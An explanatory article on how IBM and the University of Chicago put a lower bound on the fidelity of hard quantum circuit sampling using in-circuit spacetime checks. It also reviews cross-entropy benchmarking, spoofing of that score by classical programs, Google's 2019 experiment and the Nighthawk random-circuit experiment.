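# How IBM and the University of Chicago verified the correctness of quantum circuit sampling

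## What the quantum computer was asked to do

Quantum circuit sampling means running one fixed quantum circuit many times and collecting the strings of 0s and 1s it outputs. Physicists use it to look for quantum advantage, where a quantum computer does a task that no available method on a classical (ordinary) computer can do with practical resources. But if a circuit is too hard to simulate on a classical computer, nobody can compute the output it should have produced, so nobody can check the actual output against it.

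In a press release of 30 July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago jointly announced a way around this. Their researchers put a lower bound on how faithfully a quantum processor ran a hard circuit, and did so without computing the circuit's ideal output. They started with a circuit that a classical computer simulates easily, built error checks into it and measured how well the processor ran it. Then they added gates that make the circuit hard to simulate but leave the checks intact, and calculated, under assumptions about the noise, how much of the measured quality must remain. For the 64-qubit circuit in the revised version of their paper, the bound is 0.349 on a scale from 0 to 1. Classical computers have since reproduced the sampling, which undercut the claim that they could not simulate these circuits. Classical calculations also agreed with the team's estimates of quality.

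### Sampling as a task

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, has a state of the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |0⟩ and |1⟩ stand for the two bit values and the amplitudes α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit yields 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². A state of n qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ possible bitstrings. A 64-qubit state therefore has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ amplitudes, and a classical computer would need roughly 150 exabytes of memory to store them at eight bytes each.

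Gates change the amplitudes, and a circuit is a list of gates and the qubits each one acts on. The Hadamard gate, H, turns |0⟩ into the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The controlled-Z gate, CZ, acts on two qubits. It flips the sign of the amplitude of |11⟩ and leaves the other three unchanged. If two qubits start in |0⟩ and we apply H to each, then CZ, then H to the second qubit, the result is the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Measuring it gives 00 or 11 with probability 1/2 each, and never 01 or 10. These four probabilities are the circuit's output distribution, and each run samples one string from it.

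The 64-qubit circuit has the same ingredients in much larger numbers. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a ring of qubits in which 73 layers of CZ gates, 2,336 gates in all, link neighbors. Randomly chosen single-qubit gates separate the layers, and another 314 gates, called T gates, are placed among them. The output probability is spread unevenly over an enormous number of strings, in a pattern that depends on every gate, and no simple rule such as "the two bits agree" describes it. The team kept 1,389 strings, which are almost certainly all different, so counting how often each one appeared reveals nothing about the distribution.

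Sampling counts as computing, even though the strings answer no question that anybody had, because it has an input and a standard of success. The input is the description of a randomly drawn circuit, and the device must run exactly that circuit. To succeed, it must produce strings that follow the circuit's distribution. A program that tosses 64 coins produces strings of the right length but fails this standard. In the two-qubit example, coin tosses would give the forbidden results 01 and 10 half the time. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026), a post on the physics blog Quantum Frontiers, grants that the task has no purpose beyond being hard but defends it. *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026) likewise treats sampling as a controlled benchmark and not as an application for end users.

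### Fidelity, Pauli operations and T gates

The team's bound is on fidelity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a processor's output state matches the ideal state. If |ψ⟩ is the ideal state and ρ is the processor's output state averaged over runs, then the fidelity is F = ⟨ψ|ρ|ψ⟩. For example, a processor has fidelity 0.35 if it prepares the ideal state in 35% of its runs and a state with no overlap with it in the rest.

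Fidelity describes the state just before measurement, whereas the task concerns the strings that measurement produces. An inequality that Qiu and colleagues also use links the two. It limits the total variation distance between the actual and ideal output distributions to at most √(1 − F). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of strings. Perfect fidelity therefore guarantees perfect sampling. At F = 0.349, the bound is a loose 0.81, though the true distance may be far smaller.

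Errors in a quantum computer are easiest to describe with the Pauli operations X, Y and Z. X swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. Z leaves |0⟩ alone and flips the sign of |1⟩. Y does both, up to a constant factor. A Pauli fault is an unwanted Pauli operation on one or more qubits at some point in the circuit. If an unwanted Z acts on one qubit of the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, the state becomes (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2, which has no overlap with the original, so the fidelity drops to 0. A measurement still gives 00 or 11 with equal probability, so output that looks correct is weaker evidence of a correct state than high fidelity is.

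Some gates turn Pauli operations into other Pauli operations. For example, applying H, then X, then H has the same effect as applying Z (HXH = Z). Similarly, an X on the first qubit before a CZ gate is equivalent to an X on the first qubit and a Z on the second after it. Circuits made only of such gates are called Clifford circuits, and a classical computer can simulate them efficiently no matter how many qubits they entangle.

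The simulation tracks stabilizers instead of amplitudes. A stabilizer of a state is a Pauli operation that leaves the state unchanged. For example, Z is a stabilizer of |0⟩. The two-qubit circuit above shows the method. ZI means a Z on the first qubit alone, and IZ means a Z on the second alone.

- The starting state |00⟩ has the stabilizers ZI and IZ.
- H on both qubits turns these into XI and IX.
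- CZ turns them into XZ and ZX.
- H on the second qubit turns them into XX and ZZ.

The final pair determines the state completely, and ZZ alone implies that the two measured bits agree. For n qubits, a program needs n independent stabilizers, each of which takes two bits per qubit plus one for a sign. For 64 qubits, the total is 8,256 bits, or about a kilobyte, compared with the 150 exabytes needed for a full list of amplitudes.

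The T gate removes this efficiency. It multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by e^(iπ/4), an eighth of a full turn, and leaves |0⟩ unchanged. It also leaves a Z unchanged, but it turns an X into (X + Y)/√2, a sum of two Pauli operations. Each further T gate can double the number of terms, so a naive program that kept every term might have to track up to 2³¹⁴ of them after 314 T gates. Better methods exist, and for them the position of the T gates in the circuit matters more than their number.

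### The two demands on a quantum advantage claim

IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, which the company published alongside the press release, sets two conditions for quantum advantage. The computation must be beyond what classical computing can achieve alone, and somebody must be able to validate the result rigorously. UChicago News' *IBM, UChicago demonstrate ‘quantum advantage,’ outperforming traditional computers with a quantum computer* expresses the same conditions differently, saying that advantage begins where quantum computers have confirmably outperformed classical ones on computations that people can trust.

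The demands conflict, as Qiu and colleagues observe, because the obvious way to validate an output is to compute it classically, and a circuit that permits this is not hard. They also require different kinds of evidence. Hardness is a claim about every classical method, including those that nobody has yet devised. Theory can support it for ever larger circuits, but for one particular circuit the support consists mostly of estimated run times for known algorithms, and a single better algorithm can overturn it. IBM's release accordingly claimed to have gone beyond "leading classical simulation methods". A lower bound on fidelity is a claim about what one processor did on one occasion. The discovery of a better classical algorithm does not refute it, and if that algorithm can compute the ideal output probabilities, it can be used to test the bound.

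The team uses two circuits to address the conflict between making a circuit hard to simulate and being able to verify its output. The reference circuit, a Clifford circuit with checks, is easy to simulate, so the team can measure quality directly. The doped circuit adds T gates to the reference circuit to make it hard to simulate.

### The announcement and what followed

*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* reported a computation that took about 15 minutes on 70 qubits arranged in a line. The first version appeared as a preprint on 28 July 2026, two days before the announcement, according to the trade site PostQuantum. Its authors include Simon Martiel, Ali Javadi-Abhari and Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, as well as Bill Fefferman, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, and Soumik Ghosh, a graduate student in his group. Gambetta said in IBM's release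 that "we are now firmly in the quantum advantage era". Two other papers came out that day as part of the same announcement, one from the company Qedma and its partners and one from the company Algorithmiq. They addressed different problems and used different methods of validation. PostQuantum accepted that the advances in verification were real but doubted that three results with three different standards of evidence justified declaring an era of quantum advantage.

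The "70 logical qubits" in IBM's release were protected by error detection, not full error correction, although the release also describes a new "error correction" method. Physicists commonly use "logical qubit" for a qubit whose information a code spreads over several physical ones, so that a control system can locate a fault, undo it and let the computation continue. Here, the processor instead ran 70 data qubits, which carry the computation, alongside 27 check qubits, whose measurement reveals faults. When a check indicated a fault, the team discarded the entire run instead of correcting the fault, a procedure called post-selection.

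The term is defensible because codes that only detect errors also have logical qubits, but it can suggest more than the experiment showed. IBM's explanation more plainly describes keeping only the runs that pass the checks. The roughly tenfold reduction in effective gate error that IBM advertised depends on this selection. Faults that no check detects remain in the selected runs, which is one reason the team's fidelity bounds are well below 1.

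The team posted its circuits and samples on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public site where groups submit quantum and classical results for the same problems. In August 2026, Manabe and colleagues, based at the Singapore University of Technology and Design and the chip maker NVIDIA, calculated the ideal probability of each of the 2,051 strings that IBM had published for the 70-qubit chain. Their results were compatible with the team's fidelity bound. Their method exploited the chain's open ends, so the team joined the ends to form a ring and replaced the experiment in its paper. The revision dates from between August and November 2026, because it responds to the simulation of the chain and others had attacked the ring by November.

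The two versions report different circuits, and figures for one do not apply to the other.

| | 70-qubit chain (first version) | 64-qubit ring (revised version) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of data qubits | open line | closed loop |
| Check qubits | 27 | 12 |
| Layers of CZ gates | 70 | 73 |
| CZ gates between data qubits | 2,415 | 2,336 |
| T gates | 468 | 314 |

In November Qiu and colleagues, most of them in Shanghai, went beyond scoring IBM's strings and sampled their own for the ring. Using eight graphics processors, they took about as long as the quantum computer had and achieved higher fidelity. Within a week of the Qiu group's submission to the tracker, the IBM and Chicago team posted another 64-qubit circuit, with many more T gates in its first half. The Qiu group's method cannot handle that circuit, but the circuit's certified fidelity is lower, at 0.162.

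## Why earlier sampling results could not be checked at full size

Most earlier sampling experiments used random circuit sampling (RCS), which runs circuits with randomly chosen gates. Experimenters scored the results by computing the probability of each output string in a perfect run and averaging those probabilities. Nobody could compute the probabilities for the circuits used to claim quantum advantage, so the experimenters estimated the score from easier circuits.

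### Scoring strings by their ideal probabilities

The usual score is linear cross-entropy benchmarking (XEB). For n qubits,

F_XEB = 2ⁿ × (mean ideal probability of the observed strings) − 1.

Suppose a two-qubit circuit should give its four strings with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A perfect sampler outputs the most likely string half the time, the next 30% of the time, and so on. The mean ideal probability of its strings is therefore 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365, and its score is 4 × 0.365 − 1 = 0.46. Strings chosen by coin toss have a mean of 0.25 and score 0. A processor that runs perfectly half the time and outputs coin tosses the other half scores 0.23, and dividing that by 0.46 gives the share of perfect runs, 0.5.

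For large random circuits the division is unnecessary, because a perfect sampler scores about 1. Each string's amplitude is the sum of many contributions with effectively random phases. This makes some strings likelier than others, much as interference produces bright and dim speckles in reflected laser light, and the probabilities follow the Porter-Thomas distribution. Let z = 2ⁿp be a string's probability as a multiple of the average. The share of strings near a given z falls off as e^(−z), so about 37% of all strings are likelier than average. A perfect sampler picks strings in proportion to z, so its output follows z·e^(−z), and about 74% of its samples come from that 37%. The mean of z is 2 for its samples and 1 for strings generated by coin tosses, which gives scores of 1 and 0.

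Reading the score as a fidelity requires one more assumption, which Google set out in its *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019). Google modeled the processor's output as the ideal state with weight F and an erroneous state with weight 1 − F, and assumed that strings from the erroneous state are uncorrelated with the ideal probabilities. The mean of z is then 2F + (1 − F) = 1 + F, so the score equals F. Google tested the assumption by simulating random circuits with a single Pauli fault added. The faulty circuits' scores against the original circuit shrank toward zero as qubits were added, roughly as 2^(−n/2), because later gates spread the fault over the whole output. *Random quantum circuits transform local noise into global white noise* (2021) gives a theoretical basis for this behavior.

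A logarithmic version of XEB averages ln(2ⁿp) and adds Euler's constant (about 0.577). Under Porter-Thomas statistics, it also gives 1 for a perfect sampler and 0 for coin tosses. Its statistical error is smaller than the linear version's when the fidelity is above about 0.32, but experimenters prefer the linear version at the low fidelities typical of RCS. At those fidelities, the linear version's error is about 1/√N for N strings, so detecting a fidelity F takes more than 1/F² strings.

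Both versions need the ideal probability of every observed string, which classical computers cannot compute for hard circuits. Ahead of Google's experiment, Villalonga, Boixo and colleagues (2019) acknowledged this limit in *A flexible high-performance simulator for verifying and benchmarking quantum circuits*. They expected XEB to require about a million strings and an exact amplitude for each. They proposed extrapolating from smaller, shallower or structurally simpler circuits when classical computers could not compute the amplitudes.

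Noise can make a sampling experiment easier to imitate on a classical computer than to verify. A classical simulator that only has to match a fidelity of 0.002 can do about 0.002 of the work of an exact simulation, as Villalonga and colleagues' simulator did. Computing the score still requires the exact probabilities, however noisy the processor was.

### Google's 2019 experiment

Google ran its circuits on Sycamore, a superconducting processor, using 53 qubits and 20 cycles. A cycle is a layer of single-qubit gates followed by a layer of two-qubit gates, and the largest circuits had 430 two-qubit gates. To estimate the score, the team divided the qubits into two halves connected by only 35 of the 430 gates. Removing all 35 produced a "patch circuit", whose halves the team could score separately before multiplying their fidelities. Removing only the earliest 22 produced an "elided circuit",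 whose halves still became entangled but which took much less computation to simulate than the original.

Google first compared these substitutes with full circuits of up to 38 qubits and 14 cycles, which it could still score directly. The patch estimates typically differed from the full scores by about 5%. The ratio of elided to full scores averaged 1.01, with a standard deviation of 5%. Google also predicted the patch results to within 10–20% by multiplying together the separately measured success rates of the gates and measurements. At 53 qubits and 20 cycles, it ran elided versions of ten circuits, took three million strings from each, and based its fidelity claim for the hard circuits on the results. The linear score was (2.24 ± 0.18) × 10⁻³ and the logarithmic one (2.34 ± 0.23) × 10⁻³.

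Sycamore took 200 seconds to produce its samples, and Google estimated that a classical supercomputer would need 10,000 years. Qiu and colleagues point out in their history that this estimate applied to one particular algorithm and was not a lower bound. Other researchers soon estimated that the same task would take two and a half days. *Solving the sampling problem of the Sycamore quantum circuits* (2021) then matched the experiment's score classically by removing a few gates and accepting the loss of fidelity. Later work cut the time to hours and then minutes. *Leapfrogging Sycamore* (2024) reported sampling seven times faster than the quantum processor, using 1,432 graphics processors.

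Google's fidelity estimate has held up much better. *Verifying quantum supremacy experiments with multiple amplitude tensor network contraction* (2022) describes a method that computes exact amplitudes for Sycamore's circuits, taking only about 2.5 times as long per string as the processor itself. Dominik Hangleiter, the physicist who wrote the Quantum Frontiers essay, reports that researchers have since calculated the score of the 2019 samples and that it agrees with Google's estimate within the error bars. This is good evidence that scores on elided circuits predict scores on full ones. It is weaker evidence that the score equals the fidelity, because whether they match depends on the noise.

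### How a high score can hide a low fidelity

XEB needs an output distribution that is spread over many strings but still uneven. A shallow circuit can leave the probability concentrated on relatively few strings, and a perfect sampler then scores well above 1. A Clifford circuit gives the same probability to every string it can produce. If it can produce all 2ⁿ strings, a perfect sampler scores 0, just as coin tosses do.

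XEB is also reliable only for certain kinds of noise. It overestimates the fidelity of a processor with many Z faults immediately before measurement, because the measured bits do not reveal those faults. According to *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), XEB requires noise that is weak, similar across the processor and independent from one moment to the next. The IBM and Chicago team therefore used XEB only as a secondary check, on a version of its circuit with 75 T gates.

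Strong noise breaks the link between the score and the fidelity even when the faults are independent. If each qubit suffers a fault with probability ε in each layer, the fidelity of n qubits after d layers falls roughly as e^(−εnd). But small groups of qubits also contribute to the score. Each group is exposed only to its own faults, so its bits can stay correlated with the ideal output after the whole state has lost almost all its fidelity. Broken connections to the rest of the circuit reduce the group's contribution, but the reduction does not grow with n. Once εn is large enough, these local correlations dominate the score, which then decays at a fixed rate per layer while the fidelity keeps falling much faster.

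*A sharp phase transition in linear cross-entropy benchmarking* (Ware, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) showed that the breakdown occurs abruptly at a critical value of εn, which depends on the circuit's layout and on how strongly its two-qubit gates entangle. According to Hangleiter, Google's 2019 experiment was right at the critical value, and its later one was well below it.

A classical program can exploit the same weakness to get a high score without sampling correctly, which physicists call spoofing. In the two-qubit example, a program that always outputs the most likely string scores 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1, more than twice the score of a perfect sampler, because the score does not test the whole distribution. Finding the most likely string is hard in a large circuit, so practical spoofers instead cut the circuit into pieces by deleting the gates between them, simulate each piece separately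 and join the resulting bits.

*Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking in Shallow Quantum Circuits* (2020) described an early attack on shallow circuits. *Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage* (2021) extended the approach to commonly used random circuits and found that the spoofer's score scaled better with system size than a noisy quantum processor's. The attack works because the score is roughly the sum of the contributions from separate pieces of the circuit, while the fidelity is their product. Two pieces that each contribute 0.0001 give a score of about 0.0002 but a fidelity of about 10⁻⁸.

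Aaronson and Gunn (2019), in *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking*, proved that spoofing is hard if no efficient classical algorithm can estimate a given string's probability even slightly better than by always guessing 1/2ⁿ. That premise is a conjecture, and the known spoofers show that it fails for some kinds of random circuit. For the circuits that Google and a group at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) used, Hangleiter puts the spoofers' loss at a factor of e^(−0.4) to e^(−0.5) per layer and the experiments' loss at e^(−0.2) to e^(−0.4). The experiments are ahead, but by a small enough margin that a better spoofer might overtake them.

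### Why more strings do not solve the problem

Testing the output distribution directly would avoid these assumptions, but it would require too many strings. *Sample complexity of device-independently certified "quantum supremacy"* (Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2019) showed this for the main sampling proposals. It considers a checker that has unlimited computing power and knows every ideal probability exactly, but treats the processor as a black box. The checker must usually accept if the distribution is right and usually reject if it differs from the ideal by more than a distance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of random circuit, the number of strings required grows at least as fast as (2ⁿδ)^(1/4)/ε², which is exponential in the number of qubits, n.

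Checking the samples takes many strings because the distribution is so flat. A faulty processor might make a random half of the strings a little too likely and the other half a little too rare. A string that appears only once gives no information about which half it belongs to, so the checker has to see strings repeat. Repeats are extremely rare when no string has a substantial probability. The number of strings needed is at least about 1/√p₀, where p₀ is the largest ideal probability.

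For 64 qubits with Porter-Thomas statistics, the most likely string is only about 44 times as likely as the average string. The bound is then around 600 million strings, ignoring constant factors. IBM's processor kept 1,389 strings from the 64-qubit ring in 14.5 minutes, and at that rate it would need about 13 years to collect 600 million.

This obstacle does not depend on computational hardness. Hangleiter and colleagues note that certifying even coin tosses this way requires exponentially many samples, although any computer can produce them. XEB needs far fewer strings because it measures a single average and does not try to exclude every wrong distribution. Tasks whose answers are concentrated on a few outcomes also avoid the obstacle. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, and some proposals plant a secret pattern in the circuit so that its output can be checked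 too. For a broad output distribution, though, a checker has to assume something about the processor or gather evidence beyond the strings.

### The current debate

Fewer than half of the researchers in the field whom Hangleiter informally polled believed that anybody had achieved quantum advantage, and he thinks that many dismissed the whole line of work after the 2019 experiment was simulated. In his essay, revised in December 2026, he argues that they are wrong. Later experiments used up to 83 superconducting qubits, and Quantinuum used 98 trapped-ion qubits. Classical computers have reproduced the 2019 samples but none of the later RCS experiments, although simulating a 56-qubit one from USTC is now feasible.

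Hangleiter concedes that the evidence is "a proxy of a proxy of the quantum fidelity", because the experimenters use easier circuits to estimate the score, and the score to estimate the fidelity. He trusts the result because extrapolations from small circuits to large ones agree with extrapolations from simplified circuits to full ones, and because the teams measured their noise in detail. For all of this evidence to be misleading, several errors would have to coincide just as the circuits become hard to simulate. Hangleiter compares this evidence to the Bell tests of the 1980s, which convinced most physicists that quantum mechanics violates local realism even though contrived alternative explanations remained.

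The comparison is persuasive evidence that quantum advantage is physically possible, but it is less useful to a customer who suspects a quantum computer's owner of cheating. Hangleiter himself calls verification the biggest weakness of these experiments.

Part of the disagreement is over what the processor has to do. If the task is to reach a certain XEB score, better spoofers could defeat the claim. Hangleiter prefers to require a state of a given fidelity that could have been measured in any combination of the X, Y and Z bases. Without the condition on bases, the requirement would demand almost nothing. For a typical random circuit, a state with the same phases as the ideal one but equal probabilities for all strings has a fidelity of about π/4, or 0.79, with the ideal state. Measuring it in the standard basis still gives only uniformly random bits.

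Another gap is that the strongest theoretical arguments for hardness apply to nearly perfect sampling, whereas the superconducting experiments reached fidelities of around 0.001. Hangleiter considers this the best objection to his position. He answers that known simulation methods reduce the computation only in proportion to the fidelity, and that years of effort have produced nothing fundamentally better. This makes it reasonable to expect that low-fidelity sampling is also hard, but does not prove it.

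### The Nighthawk experiment

*Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used the standard approach. The team, mostly from the company BlueQubit, ran RCS on IBM's 120-qubit Nighthawk processor through IBM's cloud service. The paper first appeared in September, and the figures here come from its December revision. The largest circuit used 78 qubits, 40 cycles and 1,330 CZ gates, and the processor produced a million strings from it in 22 seconds. The supercomputer Frontier would need an estimated 1,200 years to compute the ideal probabilities, even with unlimited memory.

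The team therefore estimated the fidelity in two other ways. It cut the circuit into three or four patches of at most 26 qubits, which it could simulate exactly. It divided each patch's score by that of a perfect sampler and multiplied the results. To avoid depending on one cut, it used five partitions for each number of patches, with three random circuits for each partition. Patches also make the signal easier to detect, because a total fidelity of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to roughly 0.06 for each of three patches, which is large enough to detect with a few thousand strings.

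The other method, mirror benchmarking, needs no simulation. The processor runs a circuit for half the cycles and then runs its inverse, and the experimenters count how often the original input string returns. Errors in the second half could cancel errors in the first and make the processor look better than it is. The team suppressed this effect with Pauli twirling, which inserts random Pauli gates that cancel in the ideal circuit but turn systematic errors into random ones. The team also started from random strings with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, because the processor misread a 1 as a 0 about three times as often as it misread a 0 as a 1.

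The two methods agreed at every depth from 20 to 40 cycles. In a fit to the mirror results, the fidelity is multiplied by 0.818 each cycle and reaches 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ at 40 cycles. But neither method includes all of the full circuit's gates. The patch circuits omit the gates between patches, and the team designed the mirror circuits to omit a similar number. With three patches, the cuts remove 16 to 21 of the 133 links between neighboring qubits. If the missing gates fail at the processor's median rate of about 0.15%, the full circuit's fidelity would be roughly a quarter lower than the quoted value. Martiel and colleagues write that mirror benchmarking also assumes the noise has no memory, does not depend on the gates, and is uniform within each layer.

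Sedrakyan and colleagues also tried to spoof their own experiment. Attacks that needed almost no computation had scores consistent with zero at 40 cycles. The strongest attack cut off a single corner qubit and scored about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, close to the processor's estimated 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. However, it requires exact samples from the other 77 qubits, which would take about 3,000 times the computation estimated for imitating the noisy experiment.

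Even if the ideal probabilities were computed, the team collected too few strings to check the largest circuit with XEB. The processor ran that circuit twice and produced two million strings in total. With that many strings, the statistical error of XEB is about 7 × 10⁻⁴, four times the score it would have to detect. Even reducing the error to the size of the score would take about 31 million strings.

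## How checks inside the circuit detect errors

A random circuit has no structure that reveals faults, so the Nighthawk team had to infer the fidelity of its largest circuit from other circuits. Martiel and colleagues instead started from a Clifford circuit, whose gates change Pauli operations in a predictable way, so check qubits can reveal faults during a run. With 12 check qubits and post-selection, the fidelity of the 64-qubit Clifford circuit rose from 0.0029 to 0.38, but the processor produced usable strings about 990 times more slowly.

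### The Clifford skeleton

The underlying Clifford circuit, which the team calls the skeleton, acts on 64 data qubits in a ring. It begins with a Hadamard gate on every qubit, followed by 73 layers of CZ gates. The layers alternate between coupling each qubit to its neighbor on one side and coupling it to its neighbor on the other. Each layer therefore has 32 CZ gates, for a total of 2,336.

After each CZ layer, every qubit goes through one of two single-qubit gates, which the team picked at random. One is √X, which has the effect of X when applied twice. The other is an S gate followed by √X. The S gate multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by i, a quarter turn, and equals two T gates in a row. Up to a sign, S turns X into Y, and √X turns Z into Y, so the random choices randomize the path of any Pauli operation through the circuit. A last layer of single-qubit Clifford gates leaves the qubits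 in a graph state. Such a state can also be made by putting every qubit in an equal superposition and applying CZ to selected pairs, which are the edges of the graph.

The depth is slightly greater than the width because 64 layers are enough, in principle, to make any graph state on a ring of 64 qubits. To see how entangled their state was, Martiel and colleagues split the qubits into two groups in 100 million random ways. The lowest entanglement entropy they found was 27, against a maximum of 32. Strong entanglement makes some methods of classical simulation harder. The gates that produce it also help reveal errors, because they carry the effects of a fault around the ring to where check qubits can detect them.

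### Pauli operations that cancel

*Single-shot error mitigation by coherent Pauli checks* (2022) describes an earlier method that puts a Pauli operation P before a Clifford circuit C and a matching operation P′ after it. P′ is the operation that C turns P into, so applying P, C and P′ in that order has the same effect as C alone. A fault between P and P′ can break this equivalence, which makes the fault detectable. But a deep circuit usually turns even a single-qubit Pauli operation into one that acts on most of the qubits, while a check qubit connects directly to only a few. Reaching the others takes extra gates, which add noise.

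In *Low-overhead error detection with spacetime codes*, Martiel and Javadi-Abhari (2025) instead spread the Pauli operations through the inside of the circuit. In their simulations of a circuit with 26 qubits and 52 layers, this method kept about a thousand times as many runs as measuring stabilizers at the end of the circuit, and the error rate among the kept runs was 70% lower.

Their definition of a check uses wires. A wire is the stretch of a qubit's path between two successive gates. For a Pauli operation P on wire w, let A be the part of the circuit before w. Then B(P, w) = A†PA is the Pauli operation that would have the same effect at the very start of the circuit. Pauli operations P₁, …, P_k on wires w₁, …, w_k form a valid spacetime check if

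B(P₁, w₁) · B(P₂, w₂) · … · B(P_k, w_k) = I,

where I is the identity, the operation that does nothing, and an overall phase does not matter. Adding all k operations to the circuit then changes nothing. If the circuit always starts with every qubit in |0⟩, the product may also be any combination of Zs, because Z has no effect on |0⟩.

The smallest example is a circuit with one qubit and one Hadamard gate. The check consists of a Z before the gate and an X after it. Pulling the X back through the gate gives HXH = Z. Multiplying this by the Z already there gives ZZ = I, so the check is valid.

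To measure it, we add a check qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The check qubit controls both operations, so they act on the data qubit only in the part of the joint state where the check qubit is |1⟩. We then apply a final Hadamard to the check qubit and measure it.

- With no fault, the data qubit undergoes H in the |0⟩ part and Z, H, X in the |1⟩ part. These have the same effect, so the check qubit returns to its starting state and the outcome is 0.
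- With a Z fault just after the Hadamard, the |0⟩ part undergoes ZH (read from right to left) and the |1⟩ part undergoes XZHZ, which equals −ZH. The minus sign turns the check qubit into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, and the outcome is 1.
- With an X fault in the same place, both parts undergo XH. No minus sign appears, and the outcome is 0 even though the data qubit now has an error.

A Y fault after the Hadamard also produces the minus sign. An X fault before the Hadamard has the same effect as a Z fault after it, and a Z fault before it has the same effect as an X fault after it.

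| Position of the fault | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the Hadamard | detected | detected | missed |
| Just after the Hadamard | missed | detected | detected |

This check misses every fault before the controlled Z or after the controlled X, since such a fault affects both parts of the state equally. The check can also introduce an error. If an X fault swaps the check qubit's |0⟩ and |1⟩ parts between its two controlled operations, each part of the state undergoes only one of the two operations that should have canceled. This leaves an unwanted X on the data qubit, but the outcome is still 0. Physicists call a fault that spreads from a check qubit to the data in this way a hook error.

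### The detecting region

Two Pauli operations anticommute if reversing their order flips the sign, as in ZX = −XZ. On a single qubit, X, Y and Z all anticommute with one another, but each commutes with itself. A check detects exactly those faults that anticommute with its operation on the part of the wire where they occur. The one-qubit check has a Z on the wire before the Hadamard and an X on the wire after it.

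In a larger circuit, the corresponding pattern covers many more wires than the check touches. To find it, a program starts from the measurement of the check qubit and works backward. Whenever it reaches one of the check's controlled Pauli operations, it adds that Pauli to the data qubit's wire. It then carries the collected operations back through the earlier gates. An X that passes through a CZ gate picks up a Z on the neighboring qubit, so the pattern can widen by one qubit on each side with every layer. The result is the check's detecting region, a list of one Pauli operation (possibly I) for every wire. Its technical name, which Martiel and colleagues use, is the back-cumulant.

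The idea of treating points in a circuit's space and time as the qubits of a code predates these experiments. In *Sparse Quantum Codes from Quantum Circuits* (2014), Bacon, Flammia and colleagues assigned a separate physical qubit to each point and turned each gate's input-output rules into small operators. For the Hadamard gate, one of the two operators is the Z-then-X pair from the example above. They wanted to design new error-correcting codes that need only small measurements, not to protect a circuit while it runs.

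Delfosse and Paetznick (2023), in *Spacetime codes of Clifford circuits*, applied the idea to faults in any Clifford circuit that contains measurements. Without faults, the measured bits of such a circuit obey fixed parity rules, for example that three particular outcomes always add up to an even number. A broken rule reveals a fault. They also proved that you can find out whether a fault flips a measurement outcome by tracing either the fault forward or the measurement backward, with the same result. One backward pass per check therefore shows whether each possible single fault would flip that check. This avoids a separate forward calculation for each of the three Pauli faults on each of the roughly 4,700 wires that follow CZ gates in the ring.

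Delfosse and Paetznick started from the measurements already in a circuit. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari addressed the practical problem of choosing which measurements to add to a circuit that has none. They found that their checks work best in deep circuits, because a detecting region needs many layers to spread. The checks miss faults near the end of the circuit, where too few gates remain to carry the effects to a check qubit.

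Checks can also miss combinations of faults that they would detect individually. In the one-qubit example, an X fault just before the Hadamard and a Y fault just after it each flip the outcome. If both occur in the same run, the flips cancel and the outcome is 0, but an X error remains on the data qubit. In general, a check detects faults only if they flip its outcome an odd number of times.

### Choosing the checks

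The ring ran on IBM Boston, a processor of IBM's Heron family. Qubits with two connections alternate with qubits that have three along a typical path through such a chip. A data qubit with three connections has a neighbor outside the ring, which can serve as a check qubit. The team restricted each check to the wires of the data qubit next to its check qubit, so the processor did not need to move quantum information to reach the check qubit. Each Pauli operation in a check therefore requires one CZ gate. The final 12 checks use 308 CZ gates, or about 26 each.

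Many valid checks exist even under this restriction. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari showed that a set of L wires has 2^(2L − r) valid checks, where r is the number of independent conditions that the Pauli operations must satisfy. One data qubit in the ring has 73 wires that follow a CZ gate, and r is at most 64 when the starting state is fixed, so there are at least 2⁸² valid checks for each candidate check qubit.

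The difficulty is to find checks that need few gates and still detect many faults. No efficient method is known for finding the check with the fewest Pauli operations in general, and that check may be useless anyway. It could consist of two operations on either side of a single CZ gate, in which case it would detect only faults at that gate and probably introduce more than it detected. The team therefore used a fast approximate search for each check qubit:

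1. Take half of the data qubit's wires and pick two of them at random.
2. Put a Pauli operation on each of the two, pull both back to the start of the circuit and multiply them. The product usually acts on many qubits.
3. From the available wires, add the Pauli operation that shrinks this product the most. Repeat until the product cancels, which gives a valid check, or until no addition shrinks it, which ends the attempt.

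With nine combinations of Pauli operations for each pair of wires and 1,000 random repetitions, the search produces up to 9,000 candidate checks. The team ranked them using a model of the processor's noise, which assumed a CZ error of 0.2% and allowed 15 different Pauli faults after each two-qubit gate. For each candidate, a program removes from the model every fault that the candidate or an earlier check detects, then adds up the rates of the remaining faults. It prefers the check with the lowest total. The total includes faults in the check's own gates, so a check that adds more noise than it removes ranks poorly. The ranking is approximate because it treats faults one at a time. The code is available in *Qiskit Paulice*, IBM's tool for adding spacetime checks to circuits.

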